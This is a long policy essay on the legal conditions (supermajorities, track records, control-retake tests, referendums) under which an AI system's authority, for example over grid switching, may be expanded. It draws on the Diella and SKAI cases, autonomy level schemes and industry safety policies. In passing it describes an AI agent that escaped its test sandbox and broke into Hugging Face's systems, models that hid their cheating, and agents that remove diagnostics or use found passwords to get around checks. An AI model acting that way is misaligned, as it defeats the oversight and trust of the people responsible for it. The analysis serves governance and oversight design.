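# Constitutional safeguards on expanding the authority of an AI system

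## AI systems with public authority and the four proposed safeguards

A government that puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work has to settle how much the system may decide. At one end the system only drafts and advises, and a person takes every decision. At the other it acts by itself and people look at the results afterwards. Moving from one to the other can take no more than a change of access rights, and nobody outside the organisation need notice. One way to slow that move down is to write conditions into law, so that an AI system gains more power over infrastructure, public decisions or its own workings only after somebody has met them. Four such conditions matter here:

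1. Lawmakers adopt the change by the majority that a constitutional amendment needs, or by a similarly raised one.
2. The system has already shown, over a stated amount of work, that it performs to a stated standard.
3. Testers have confirmed that people can take control back from the system and carry on without it.
4. Voters approve the change in a referendum.

No known constitution contains all four safeguards, so anyone drafting them has to work from partial laws, proposals and the rules of other fields.

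In an imagined case, an AI system reads measurements from the lines and substations of a regional electricity grid, predicts where the load will exceed the equipment's capacity, and recommends which switches to open or close. Engineers in the control room read each recommendation and either carry it out or ignore it. The grid's owner now asks that the system be allowed to operate the switches itself. It would be faster than the engineers, which matters when an overload on one line spreads to the next within seconds. It could also black out a district by mistake before any of the engineers noticed.

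If the owner gets what it wants, the system's *authority*, meaning what it may decide or do, changes a great deal, even if its *capability*, meaning what it is able to do, stays the same. The reverse also happens, when a much more capable version works under the old permissions. The four conditions apply to any expansion of authority, meaning any change that lets an AI system decide more, act on more, or act with less human approval (engineers often grade this last in "autonomy levels").

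A *constitution* is the highest law of a state. It creates the main offices, divides power among them and limits what they may do. A *statute* is an ordinary law, which a legislature usually passes by a simple majority. Suppose a statute forbids any AI system to switch the public's electricity on or off by itself. The next parliament can repeal that statute with a bare majority, perhaps in one clause of a bill about something else. If the same rule is in the constitution, repealing it may require the votes of two thirds of the members, a second vote after an election, or a referendum. Lawyers use the term *entrenchment* for making a rule harder to change than an ordinary statute. The drawback is that a mistaken rule becomes just as hard to correct.

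### The Albanian and Kazakh appointments

Until 2025, proposals to put an AI system in public office were mostly publicity stunts. AlgorithmWatch, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, traces them to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber organised a petition to put Alisa, Yandex's voice assistant, on the presidential ballot. AlgorithmWatch found no sign that he tried to submit the candidacy.

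Albania went further on 11 September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system, Diella, as the minister for public procurement in his new cabinet. Diella had started work that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. Rama told a party assembly that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", as bne IntelliNews quoted him in *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

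The legal act was much more limited than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama and gave him "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to the English wording in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). A second decree, of 15 September, repeated this wording and appointed a cabinet of 16 members. The broadcaster DW noted that Diella was not among them. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, as CP24 reported in *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). It was also unclear then whether Rama would ask parliament to vote on Diella.

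Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two passages. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial structure that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to the Albanian report *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the majority held that the court could not review the passages in the abstract because they concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. It also held that a fifth of the deputies could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

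The majority held that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella, because it is a computer program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own, a point that *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes at length. The court described Diella as a tool that helps process procurement data and holds no office. The judges did not rule on whether the appointment was constitutional, as ATV had pointed out in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* before the full reasons appeared.

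The court did not decide the merits, but it did lay down some principles. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and statutes give to officials. Public bodies that use AI need a clear legal basis and human supervision, and must be able to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data. Officials are responsible for how they use their legal powers through a machine. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the merits, and thought that only a natural person can do a minister's job, because a minister must bear political and legal responsibility for decisions.

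Someone drafting approval conditions could borrow the majority's principles almost unchanged, but the same judgment also held that 39 members of Albania's parliament could not bring the case. A condition on AI authority needs to name a party who may go to court when a government does not meet it. The principles also leave a practical gap. If a system ranked the bids for a contract and an official approved the top one every time, the system would in effect choose the contractor, even though the official formally held the power.

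Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, filed a separate lawsuit against the government in February 2026 and asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend the "minister". According to *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026), she says her contract covered an assistant on e-Albania and nothing political. The government calls the suit meaningless. Her complaint concerns image rights and personal data, but a similar pattern arises in questions of authority, where someone agrees to a modest role and it then grows without anyone asking them again.

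In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's largest state holding company, added an AI system called SKAI to its board of directors as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The country is now overhauling the $96 billion fund after a corruption scandal (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). At a briefing in January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, and had voted "for" on practically all of them, like the other members (BAQ.KZ, 2026, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*). That makes between 18 and 42 votes, and because the human directors voted the same way, they provide almost no evidence about whether SKAI's judgment is good.

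An association of minority shareholders then asked the financial regulator whether SKAI's appointment was legal. The regulator replied that only a natural person may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, according to the response that the association published and TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* on 15 January 2026. Article 54 of the companies statute sets this rule and makes no exception for state-owned companies. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgment and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, which means a legal duty to act in the company's interest. After the fund's sole shareholder changed the board on 25 March 2026, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) listed six members, all human. It is not clear whether SKAI had been removed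 from the board or was just not included in the list.

So the fund made the appointment even though a Kazakh statute ruled it out. The answer came three months later, in a letter to some shareholders. The fund does not appear to have scaled back its general plans for AI. Its chief executive, Nurlan Zhakypov, told a government meeting that he expected AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, as Profit.kz reported in *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*. He also said that KEGOC, the national electricity grid company, had joined a SKAI platform that handles production and financial figures in real time. Handling those figures is far from switching the electricity supply, but it resembles the stage at which the imagined grid begins.

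As far as the reports of the two cases show, nobody amended a constitution, ran a reliability test or held a popular vote beforehand. Albania held its election in May 2025, four months before Rama announced his AI minister. The closest thing to a track record is two figures from the Albanian government's website, which JavaNews reproduced in *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*: 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. These figures measure how much people used an assistant, not how often it was right, and helping citizens obtain documents is a different task from judging tenders.

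### Why the conditions should come first

Legal systems mostly let officials act and deal with abuses later. A minister who rigs a tender may lose office or go to prison. One objection to the conditions is that AI systems could be treated the same way.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that societies trust people with power partly because institutions can change a person's future if that person misuses it. This prospect can deter someone who is tempted by a shortcut before they decide to take it. An AI system has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after an accident, but this is repair rather than deterrence. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the system and not on the component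 that chose the action, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls *accountability asymmetry*.

DeBardeleben's main example comes from scientific computing. A laboratory asks an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes actions over many steps) to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either change would complete the task but hide the evidence that the scientists need. A human researcher who knowingly did this would risk their reputation. DeBardeleben distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. The agent may well predict that the change will conceal a problem and still make it if its deployment rewards finished jobs strongly enough.

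Something similar happened at full scale in July 2026, when an agent escaped its test environment during an internal security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions spanning several days, and no human had directed each step. But people had made the choices that mattered. They had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's reading, the system never abandoned its assigned objective, so he thinks a better-behaved model is only part of the remedy.

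DeBardeleben accepts that punishment could in principle work on future systems if they came to care about their own survival or reputation. He doubts that anyone should want such systems, because a system with something to protect has a reason to resist shutdown and hide its mistakes.

The more serious objection is that the *operator*, the company or public body that runs the system and answers for it in law, is already liable. When an autopilot or a medical device fails, courts and regulators hold the firm to account, so the firm takes care, and that seems to work tolerably well. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and says that his own argument depends on it. But he argues that liability affects what the machine does only through what the firm does beforehand. Liability works if the threat of a lawsuit leads the grid's owner to limit which switches the system can operate and to keep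 records that an investigator could use. Otherwise, the law applies only after the blackout. He therefore separates the question of "who pays after failure" from the question of what stops the action from going through.

This seems correct but incomplete. It also suggests that conditions imposed in advance burden careful owners fairly little, since they would want most of the same controls anyway, and mainly constrain careless ones. The conditions matter more where the possible damage is larger than anything the operator could pay for, which is plausible for a regional grid. The contrast with people is the weak point. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on human officials is often weak and not always fair, so the gap between a badly supervised minister and a well-supervised machine may be narrower than "asymmetry" implies.

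His argument also supports only two of the four safeguards. He says that trust should scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. That supports asking for evidence of past performance and, even more directly, a tested way of taking control back. He proposes engineering remedies: narrow permissions, logs, a means of undoing changes, and a rule that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver. A competent regulator could impose all of these by ordinary regulation, without a constitutional amendment or a referendum. Justifying a raised majority or a popular vote requires a further claim about who is entitled to make the decision.

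### Constitutions that companies write

The best-developed version of that claim comes from a debate about a different kind of constitution. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In outline, the model reconsiders its answers in light of the principles, such as whether an answer is harmful, illegal or unsuitable for children, and training then rewards answers that fit the principles and penalises those that don't. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) takes the principles from Anthropic's 2022 description of the method.

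A state's constitution creates offices and limits what the people in them may do, and in many countries courts can enforce it. The company's document influences how a model tends to behave, but it neither grants nor withdraws legal permission. A grid owner could connect a model trained on admirable principles to every switch in the region, and the document would give courts no basis to intervene.

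Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds two shortfalls in such documents. The first is that people can read the principles behind a model's decision but still cannot see why the model reached it. The second is that the principles do not come from any political community. When a company chooses them, it is asking the public to trust it to make political choices on everyone's behalf. He thinks publishing the principles helps somewhat with the first problem, because people can at least debate them, but does not help with the second.

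Abiri's alternative is to have the public write the document. Citizens of a jurisdiction would deliberate through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use the result in training every frontier model (the most advanced kind) that operates there, whether a government or a private firm runs it. He also proposes special AI courts and a compliance system. He calls the proposal a thought experiment and says it rests on two unproven premises: that AI will dramatically change who holds power in digital societies, and that training on written principles works as its developers claim.

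The second premise is a large assumption to make for infrastructure. Anthropic itself has not relied on training alone. When it launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour. It still released Mythos, the less restricted model, only through a trusted-access programme, because the model's hacking ability could do serious damage without safeguards. DeBardeleben cites this as a case of a company controlling access to a capability even though the model had scored well on behaviour.

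Abiri's point about who decides still holds despite this difficulty, because it applies to permissions as well as to training. If it is wrong for a company to choose the values of a widely used model on the public's behalf, it is hard to see why a grid's owner alone should decide whether a machine may cut off a town's electricity. This supports some form of public decision, but doesn't establish whether a regulator, an ordinary majority in parliament, a two-thirds majority, or the voters should make it.

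## Deciding what counts as an expansion of authority

A law needs a *trigger*, a clause that states which changes require an operator to stop and meet the approval conditions. If the trigger is too narrow, the grid's owner can expand the system's authority without ever meeting those conditions. A trigger that is too wide would require a vote in parliament even to correct a label on a screen, and the people involved would soon look for ways to avoid the requirement.

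A trigger works better if it refers to things that an inspector can look up or count. Writing "any significant increase in authority" and leaving the courts to work out the rest is quicker, but it lets the owner decide, at least at first, whether its own change is significant, and the owner has an incentive to say no.

### What can grow

A system can gain authority in six ways, and any one of them can happen while the other five stand still.

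The *field of decision* is the subject on which the system advises or decides. Diella's announced field went from citizens' documents to public tenders. For the grid, a permit could name the lines and substations it covers, so that anything else needs approval. A phrase like "assisting with grid operations" would limit very little, because it could also cover cutting off a town's power in an emergency.

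An inspector can identify the *kinds of action* a system can take from its access rights. A system with permission to send commands to a switch can operate that switch, even if the manual leaves the decision to engineers. The inspector can also compare records of access rights from month to month. But access rights don't show everything a system can bring about, since a system with no access to the switches could still send a work order to a repair crew, who would carry it out.

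To measure the *number of people affected*, the law should count the customers whom the system could cut off at once, because it may be able to disconnect all of them even if it has never disconnected anyone. This count also captures the expansion when an owner copies a system with a good record to the next region, doubling the number of homes it could disconnect without changing its code.

The law should judge *reversibility* by what happens to customers. An engineer can reverse any command in the narrow sense of closing a switch again within seconds, but a few hours without power can leave the metal solid in an aluminium smelter, and reconnecting the line won't melt it. The law could, for instance, treat any authority to cut supply for longer than a stated number of minutes as irreversible.

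*Human approval* comes in degrees. An engineer may approve each action, approve a plan for the whole night, have thirty seconds to object, or read a log the next morning. Thirty seconds is enough on a quiet afternoon but not during a storm with forty alarms sounding. Any step down this scale should count as an expansion of authority, even if a human is still involved.

An AI system's *power to change its own rules or code* should need approval, however few customers are involved. Each use of this power can further expand the system's authority in ways that no person proposed, so an owner who grants it can't state in advance what other powers the system may gain.

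A change in any one of the six should be enough to count as an expansion of authority. Adding them together in a points score would let an owner offset one change with another, for example by removing the engineer but halving the number of customers.

### Grading what a system may do

Grades spare a drafter from describing every system afresh. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a scheme that they developed at ExxonMobil for the company's own AI agents. It has five "allowed autonomy levels", which grade what an organisation permits an agent to do:

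- A1, "hands on": the agent carries out one bounded task when a person calls it, and that person corrects any mistake.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent recommends and analyses, and people carry out everything.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out a series of steps under supervision. Either a person approves its actions, or people can undo them, or there is some way of limiting the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goal and the limits beforehand but do not approve individual actions, which may be irreversible. They stay available for exceptions.
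- A5, "mind off": people write the policies and boundaries, and the agent runs the operation within them by itself.

A separate scale, from C1 to C5, grades what the agent can do and limits its permissions. An agent at C2, which can help people decide but can do little planning or acting, may go no higher than A2. Reviewers then check whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower the permission level, to A1 if necessary. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

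The scheme is clear and a regulator could adopt most of it, but the grid reveals a gap at A3. The owner might ask the system to act only after an engineer approves, or to act first and have engineers review its actions later. Both can count as A3, provided that people can undo the actions reviewed later. That may be fine for a company classifying its own software. In a public law, however, the removal of prior approval is close to the central concern, and a trigger that applied only to moves between levels would miss it.

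The classification then depends largely on what "undo" means. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's changes to stored program code as reversible and its commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Switching that cuts off customers seems closer to the industrial commands, which would raise it to A4.

The scheme also lets the organisation choose its own level, according to how much accountability it is prepared to accept. This is reasonable inside a company. For an electricity grid, the regulator should assign the level, because the people who could lose power have not agreed to the risk.

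### Who may change the rules

Even at A5, people write the policies. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) covers software in which an AI may rewrite them. Tan separates *occupancy*, meaning who carries out a decision, from *revision authority*, meaning who may change how the system makes that decision. For example, a trained model that chooses which items a computer drops from its fast memory occupies that decision, but engineers hold the revision authority if only they can retrain the model.

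Tan arranges a system's decisions in levels, and at each level somebody picks from the options that the level above has left open. On the grid the levels would look roughly like this:

- L0, purpose: what the system is for, such as keeping the region supplied, with hospitals first.
- L1, design: the components and the limits that nothing may breach. A design *D* fixes a set of admissible programs, P(*D*).
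- L2, implementation: one program *p* from that set, which in turn fixes a family of possible policies, Θ(*p*).
- L3, policy: one policy *θ* from that family, such as the load at which the system cuts a line.
- L4, runtime: a single use of the policy, such as opening one switch now.

An *adaptation* at a given level replaces the choice made there in response to new information and leaves every higher level unchanged. A system's *autonomy ceiling* is the highest level at which an AI can do this without a person. Tan ranks three kinds of system in ascending order: self-tuning systems change their policy, self-rewriting systems change their implementation, and self-architecting systems change their design, while people decide the purpose of all three.

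Tan does not count occupancy without revision authority as autonomy, and calls such a component "an expensive resident". This seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, for a power grid, where a system can cut off a town's electricity without being able to change the rules it follows. Tan assumes that each runtime decision has tiny stakes, which is true of a memory cache, where a bad choice wastes a little time, but not of a high-voltage switch. A trigger therefore needs one scale for what the system does and another for what it may alter.

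Tan also concedes that the line between policy and implementation is a convention. A threshold counts as policy if it sits in a settings file and as implementation if a programmer builds it into the code, and designers can move it from one to the other. An owner facing a ban on AI systems that "rewrite their own code" could therefore move all the system's rules into a settings file and let the system keep changing them. To prevent this, the law should treat tuning and rewriting alike and apply a test based on whether people have fixed the outer limits.

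The table below grades the steps the grid's owner might request and suggests an approval for each. It reserves slow, expensive approvals for the steps that would be hardest to reverse.

| Step on the grid | Allowed autonomy | What the system may revise | Approval needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends switching, and engineers carry it out | A2 | Nothing | None of the four safeguards; the owner lists the permissions in a public register |
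| Operates a switch after an engineer approves that action | A3 | Nothing | The regulator's, after a test of taking control back |
| Operates switches alone with later review, and no customer may lose supply | A3 | Nothing | The regulator's, after the same test and a record of reliable advice |
| Sheds load alone, cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network | A4 | Nothing | The test, a longer record, and an ordinary vote of the legislature |
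| Changes its own switching rules within limits that people fix | A5 | Policy or implementation | The test, a record, and a raised majority in the legislature |
| Changes those limits | Off the scale | Design or purpose | A raised majority and a popular vote, or a flat ban |

The legislature would vote once on whether any AI system may shed load alone, and the regulator would then check the record and the control test for each system a company submits. The raised majority for changing switching rules is the most debatable entry. Letting a system adjust a threshold by half a per cent would hardly need a constitutional safeguard if the limits were tight enough, but somebody has to set those limits, and the owner has a strong incentive to prefer loose ones.

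Older equipment needs an exemption. Many grids have simple relays that automatically disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far, and these should not require a referendum. In Tan's terms, the relay occupies the decision, and engineers hold the authority to revise it. The law could exempt any device for which people have written down the response to every input in advance. A trained model would not qualify, even if nobody ever changed it again, because nobody can write down its response to every input.

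### When the model changes and the permissions do not

Suppose the supplier sends the grid's owner a new version of the model. It still only makes recommendations, its access rights are the same, and no line of the table applies. But those access rights limited the old version partly because it was not capable enough to get around them. The new version may be able to, for example by finding a password in the maintenance records and using it to reach the switches.

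Asking voters or parliament to approve every update would be absurd. A lighter rule would tie each approval to the version that the testers examined. After an update, the owner would have to repeat the tests, and the new version could only advise until it passed. The delay would be awkward when an update repairs a security hole, so the owner would need a way to install urgent repairs first and test them afterwards.

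The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, proposes a trigger based on capability alone. The bill has little chance of passing the present Congress, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it "remains in committee", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Its drafting is still worth studying closely.

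*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A separate pause would cover "advanced AI", meaning systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

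The definition narrowed considerably during September. The early summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and also those that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", and omits the words about easy modification. Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have pointed to a system that only equalled people at many tasks, or to one that needed a little more training to do so.

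The definition has an advantage over the grid table because it covers building a system as well as using one. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an internal test. No operator had requested wider permissions, so a trigger based on permissions alone would not have covered it.

Neither the ban nor the pause would apply to a small specialised model given full control of the grid, even though this would be a very large expansion of authority. Such a model could run every switch in a region, yet do worse than a schoolchild at most other tasks and need far less than 10²⁵ operations to train.

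It is unclear whether the ban already covers existing systems. Tom's Guide describes superintelligence as theoretical, in contrast to today's chatbots, and the sponsors probably mean it that way, but the published definition doesn't contain the word "theoretical". It compares a system with "human" performance without stating whether the human is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how to count domains. A prosecutor could make an uncomfortable case that the strongest current models qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but a much weaker one if it is with the best specialists. People ought to know which comparison applies, because they could face up to 20 years in prison.

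Nobody can run the experiment that the disempowerment test describes, so a court would have to rely on experts' guesses from smaller tests. Counting training operations is much easier, and a company knows roughly how many it will need before it starts training. The pause would begin at once, which makes sense only if companies are already working on systems of that size. A fixed number can go out of date, however, which is why Zheng and colleagues avoided tying their levels to particular models or benchmarks.

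Another part of the bill poses a greater risk to existing systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign in the section-by-section summary. If Roll Call's account is right, the ban probably covers some current systems already. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the models in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

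"Modify its own functions" is also very loose. Casar told reporters that the bill targets *recursive self-improvement*, where AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). But read literally, the phrase could also cover a program that adjusts one of its own thresholds. The drafters could use Tan's levels to specify which they mean.

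OpenAI handled a capability threshold differently with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest of OpenAI's own danger thresholds. OpenAI still released the model two days later, with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

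Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system that crosses the threshold becomes illegal, whereas OpenAI kept its system and restricted what most people could do with it. OpenAI's approach looks more useful for infrastructure, since a regulator could order that if a new version of the grid system crosses a stated threshold, its permissions shrink until testers have examined it. But OpenAI wrote both the threshold and the restrictions, and can rewrite them. It also plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). A trigger based on access would catch that change, but one based on capability would miss it, because the model itself need not change.

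### Approvals that nobody reads

After eight months without a bad recommendation from the system, the grid engineers start approving its recommendations without reading them. In practice the system now operates the switches, although the owner has not applied to expand its authority or changed its access rights.

The approval rate can't show whether an AI system's authority has expanded in practice, because an engineer who approves everything may not be paying attention or may be supervising an excellent system. Requiring a minimum reading time won't help either, because people will just wait and then approve.

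Planted errors would work better. Inspectors would give the engineers faulty recommendations and count how many they catch. If the engineers catch all 60, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty. The law could treat the system as acting without approval if the engineers miss more than a stated share. The owner would then have to apply for that authority or get its staff to resume reading the recommendations.

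Sixty planted errors take up a lot of working time, and engineers who recognise a drill will be more alert than usual. A planted error in the live control room could cause a blackout, so the test has to run on a simulator, where people may behave differently. An owner who finds honest review burdensome may also ask for full autonomy sooner.

### Small steps

Suppose the law requires a vote before a system may cut off more than 10,000 customers without an engineer's approval. The owner first gives the system power over 4,000 customers, then adds 4,000 in spring and another 4,000 in autumn. Each change is well below the limit, but the system ends up with power over 12,000. Zheng and colleagues say a merit of their framework is that organisations can raise and lower autonomy in increments. This is a merit within a company, but it would also let an owner get round a public limit.

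The remedy is to compare each change with the last approved version, not with last month's. The autumn change would then need a vote. The law should also count all the systems one operator runs together, because an operator could otherwise stay under the limit by running three systems with 4,000 customers each. Emergency permissions need an end date, because a power that engineers grant during a storm can easily remain in place the next winter.

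This approach requires someone to keep a complete and current description of what each system may do, which most companies would struggle to produce today. It could also give absurd results near the limit. If a system already has power over 9,900 customers, a new housing estate on an existing line could trigger a parliamentary vote. Allowing a small margin for growth that the operator didn't choose would prevent this, but owners would then argue about which growth they had chosen.

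### Private operators

Constitutions mainly bind the state, so if a private company owns the power grid, citizens in many countries can't sue it for breaching a constitutional rule on AI.

A drafter can avoid this problem by addressing the rule to whoever issues the licence. The constitution would forbid any public body to license a grid on which an AI system sheds load on its own, unless the approval conditions have been met. The company would need the licence to run a grid, even though the constitution doesn't bind it. Ordinary statutes can also bind companies directly, as Kazakhstan's did over SKAI's board seat, and the Sanders–Casar ban would apply to any "person or entity".

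The licence route does not reach companies that don't need a licence. For example, a company might control when 200,000 electric cars charge, at 7 kilowatts each, without owning any part of the grid. Together the cars would draw 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and an AI system that switched them all on at once could cause serious trouble on the grid. The constitution could instead order the legislature to regulate anyone who controls more than a stated amount of load, licensed or not. That would cover the charging company, but only once the legislature had acted, and a legislature can leave such an order unfulfilled for years unless a court can enforce it. Binding private parties directly in the constitution would avoid the wait, but it would also let anyone with a grievance against a company's software bring a constitutional case. Judges would then end up setting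 technical limits that a regulator could revise much faster.

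## Choosing between statute, constitution and unamendable clause

The same approval conditions can be written into a company's policy, a regulator's rules, a statute or a constitution, and a few constitutions also contain clauses that nobody may amend. The choice determines who can remove the conditions and how much warning everyone else gets.

| Where the rule stands | Who can change it | How fast |
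|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leadership | The day it publishes a new version |
| Voluntary accord | Any signatory, by ceasing to follow it | At once |
| Executive order | The head of the executive | A day |
| Regulation | The regulator, usually after a consultation | Months |
| Statute | A majority in the legislature | Weeks to years, or days if the majority is in a hurry |
| Constitution | A raised majority, in some countries with a second vote or a referendum | Months to years |
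| Unamendable clause | Nobody, short of replacing the constitution | No lawful route |

### What a promise is worth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer can limit itself and later loosen the limit. The first version, of September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* gives the original wording, which is a little softer than its reputation: the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models in that situation.

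Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to commit to following the industry list on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires some delays for models that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if all the competitors at that level can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. If rivals are close behind and some of them are careless, which seems the most likely situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

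Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability levels had been hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher capability levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the policy that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

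These are decent reasons, and the last one may well be right. But they would excuse a company from almost any burdensome promise in a competitive market, and Anthropic acted on them before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have constrained it most. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, which goes too far. By Anthropic's account, the old policy led it to build the filters against chemical and biological misuse that it switched on in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. So a company policy can be a good way to try out a rule that a legislature may copy later.

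Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a poor place to keep a rule that the company will later want to escape. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to be independent of its investors. The public may see the new text only on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, for instance by giving the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Others loosened it. Since July, the company has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. If a grid's owner kept its conditions for expanding an AI system's authority in a document like this, its board could remove them in one meeting.

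On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. A joint promise might hold better because each company can watch the others, but the accord lets each choose its own auditor and method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both truthfully report a clean audit after examining quite different things.

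The signatories justify the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not any law requires them. They also accept that "it may make sense" to put the steps into law as the technology develops, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

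Voluntary cooperation can expose companies to antitrust claims. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A statute that required the same controls would give the companies a much stronger defense. The accord hardly matters for the grid, because it covers how developers oversee their models and doesn't bind a utility that connects one of those models to its switches.

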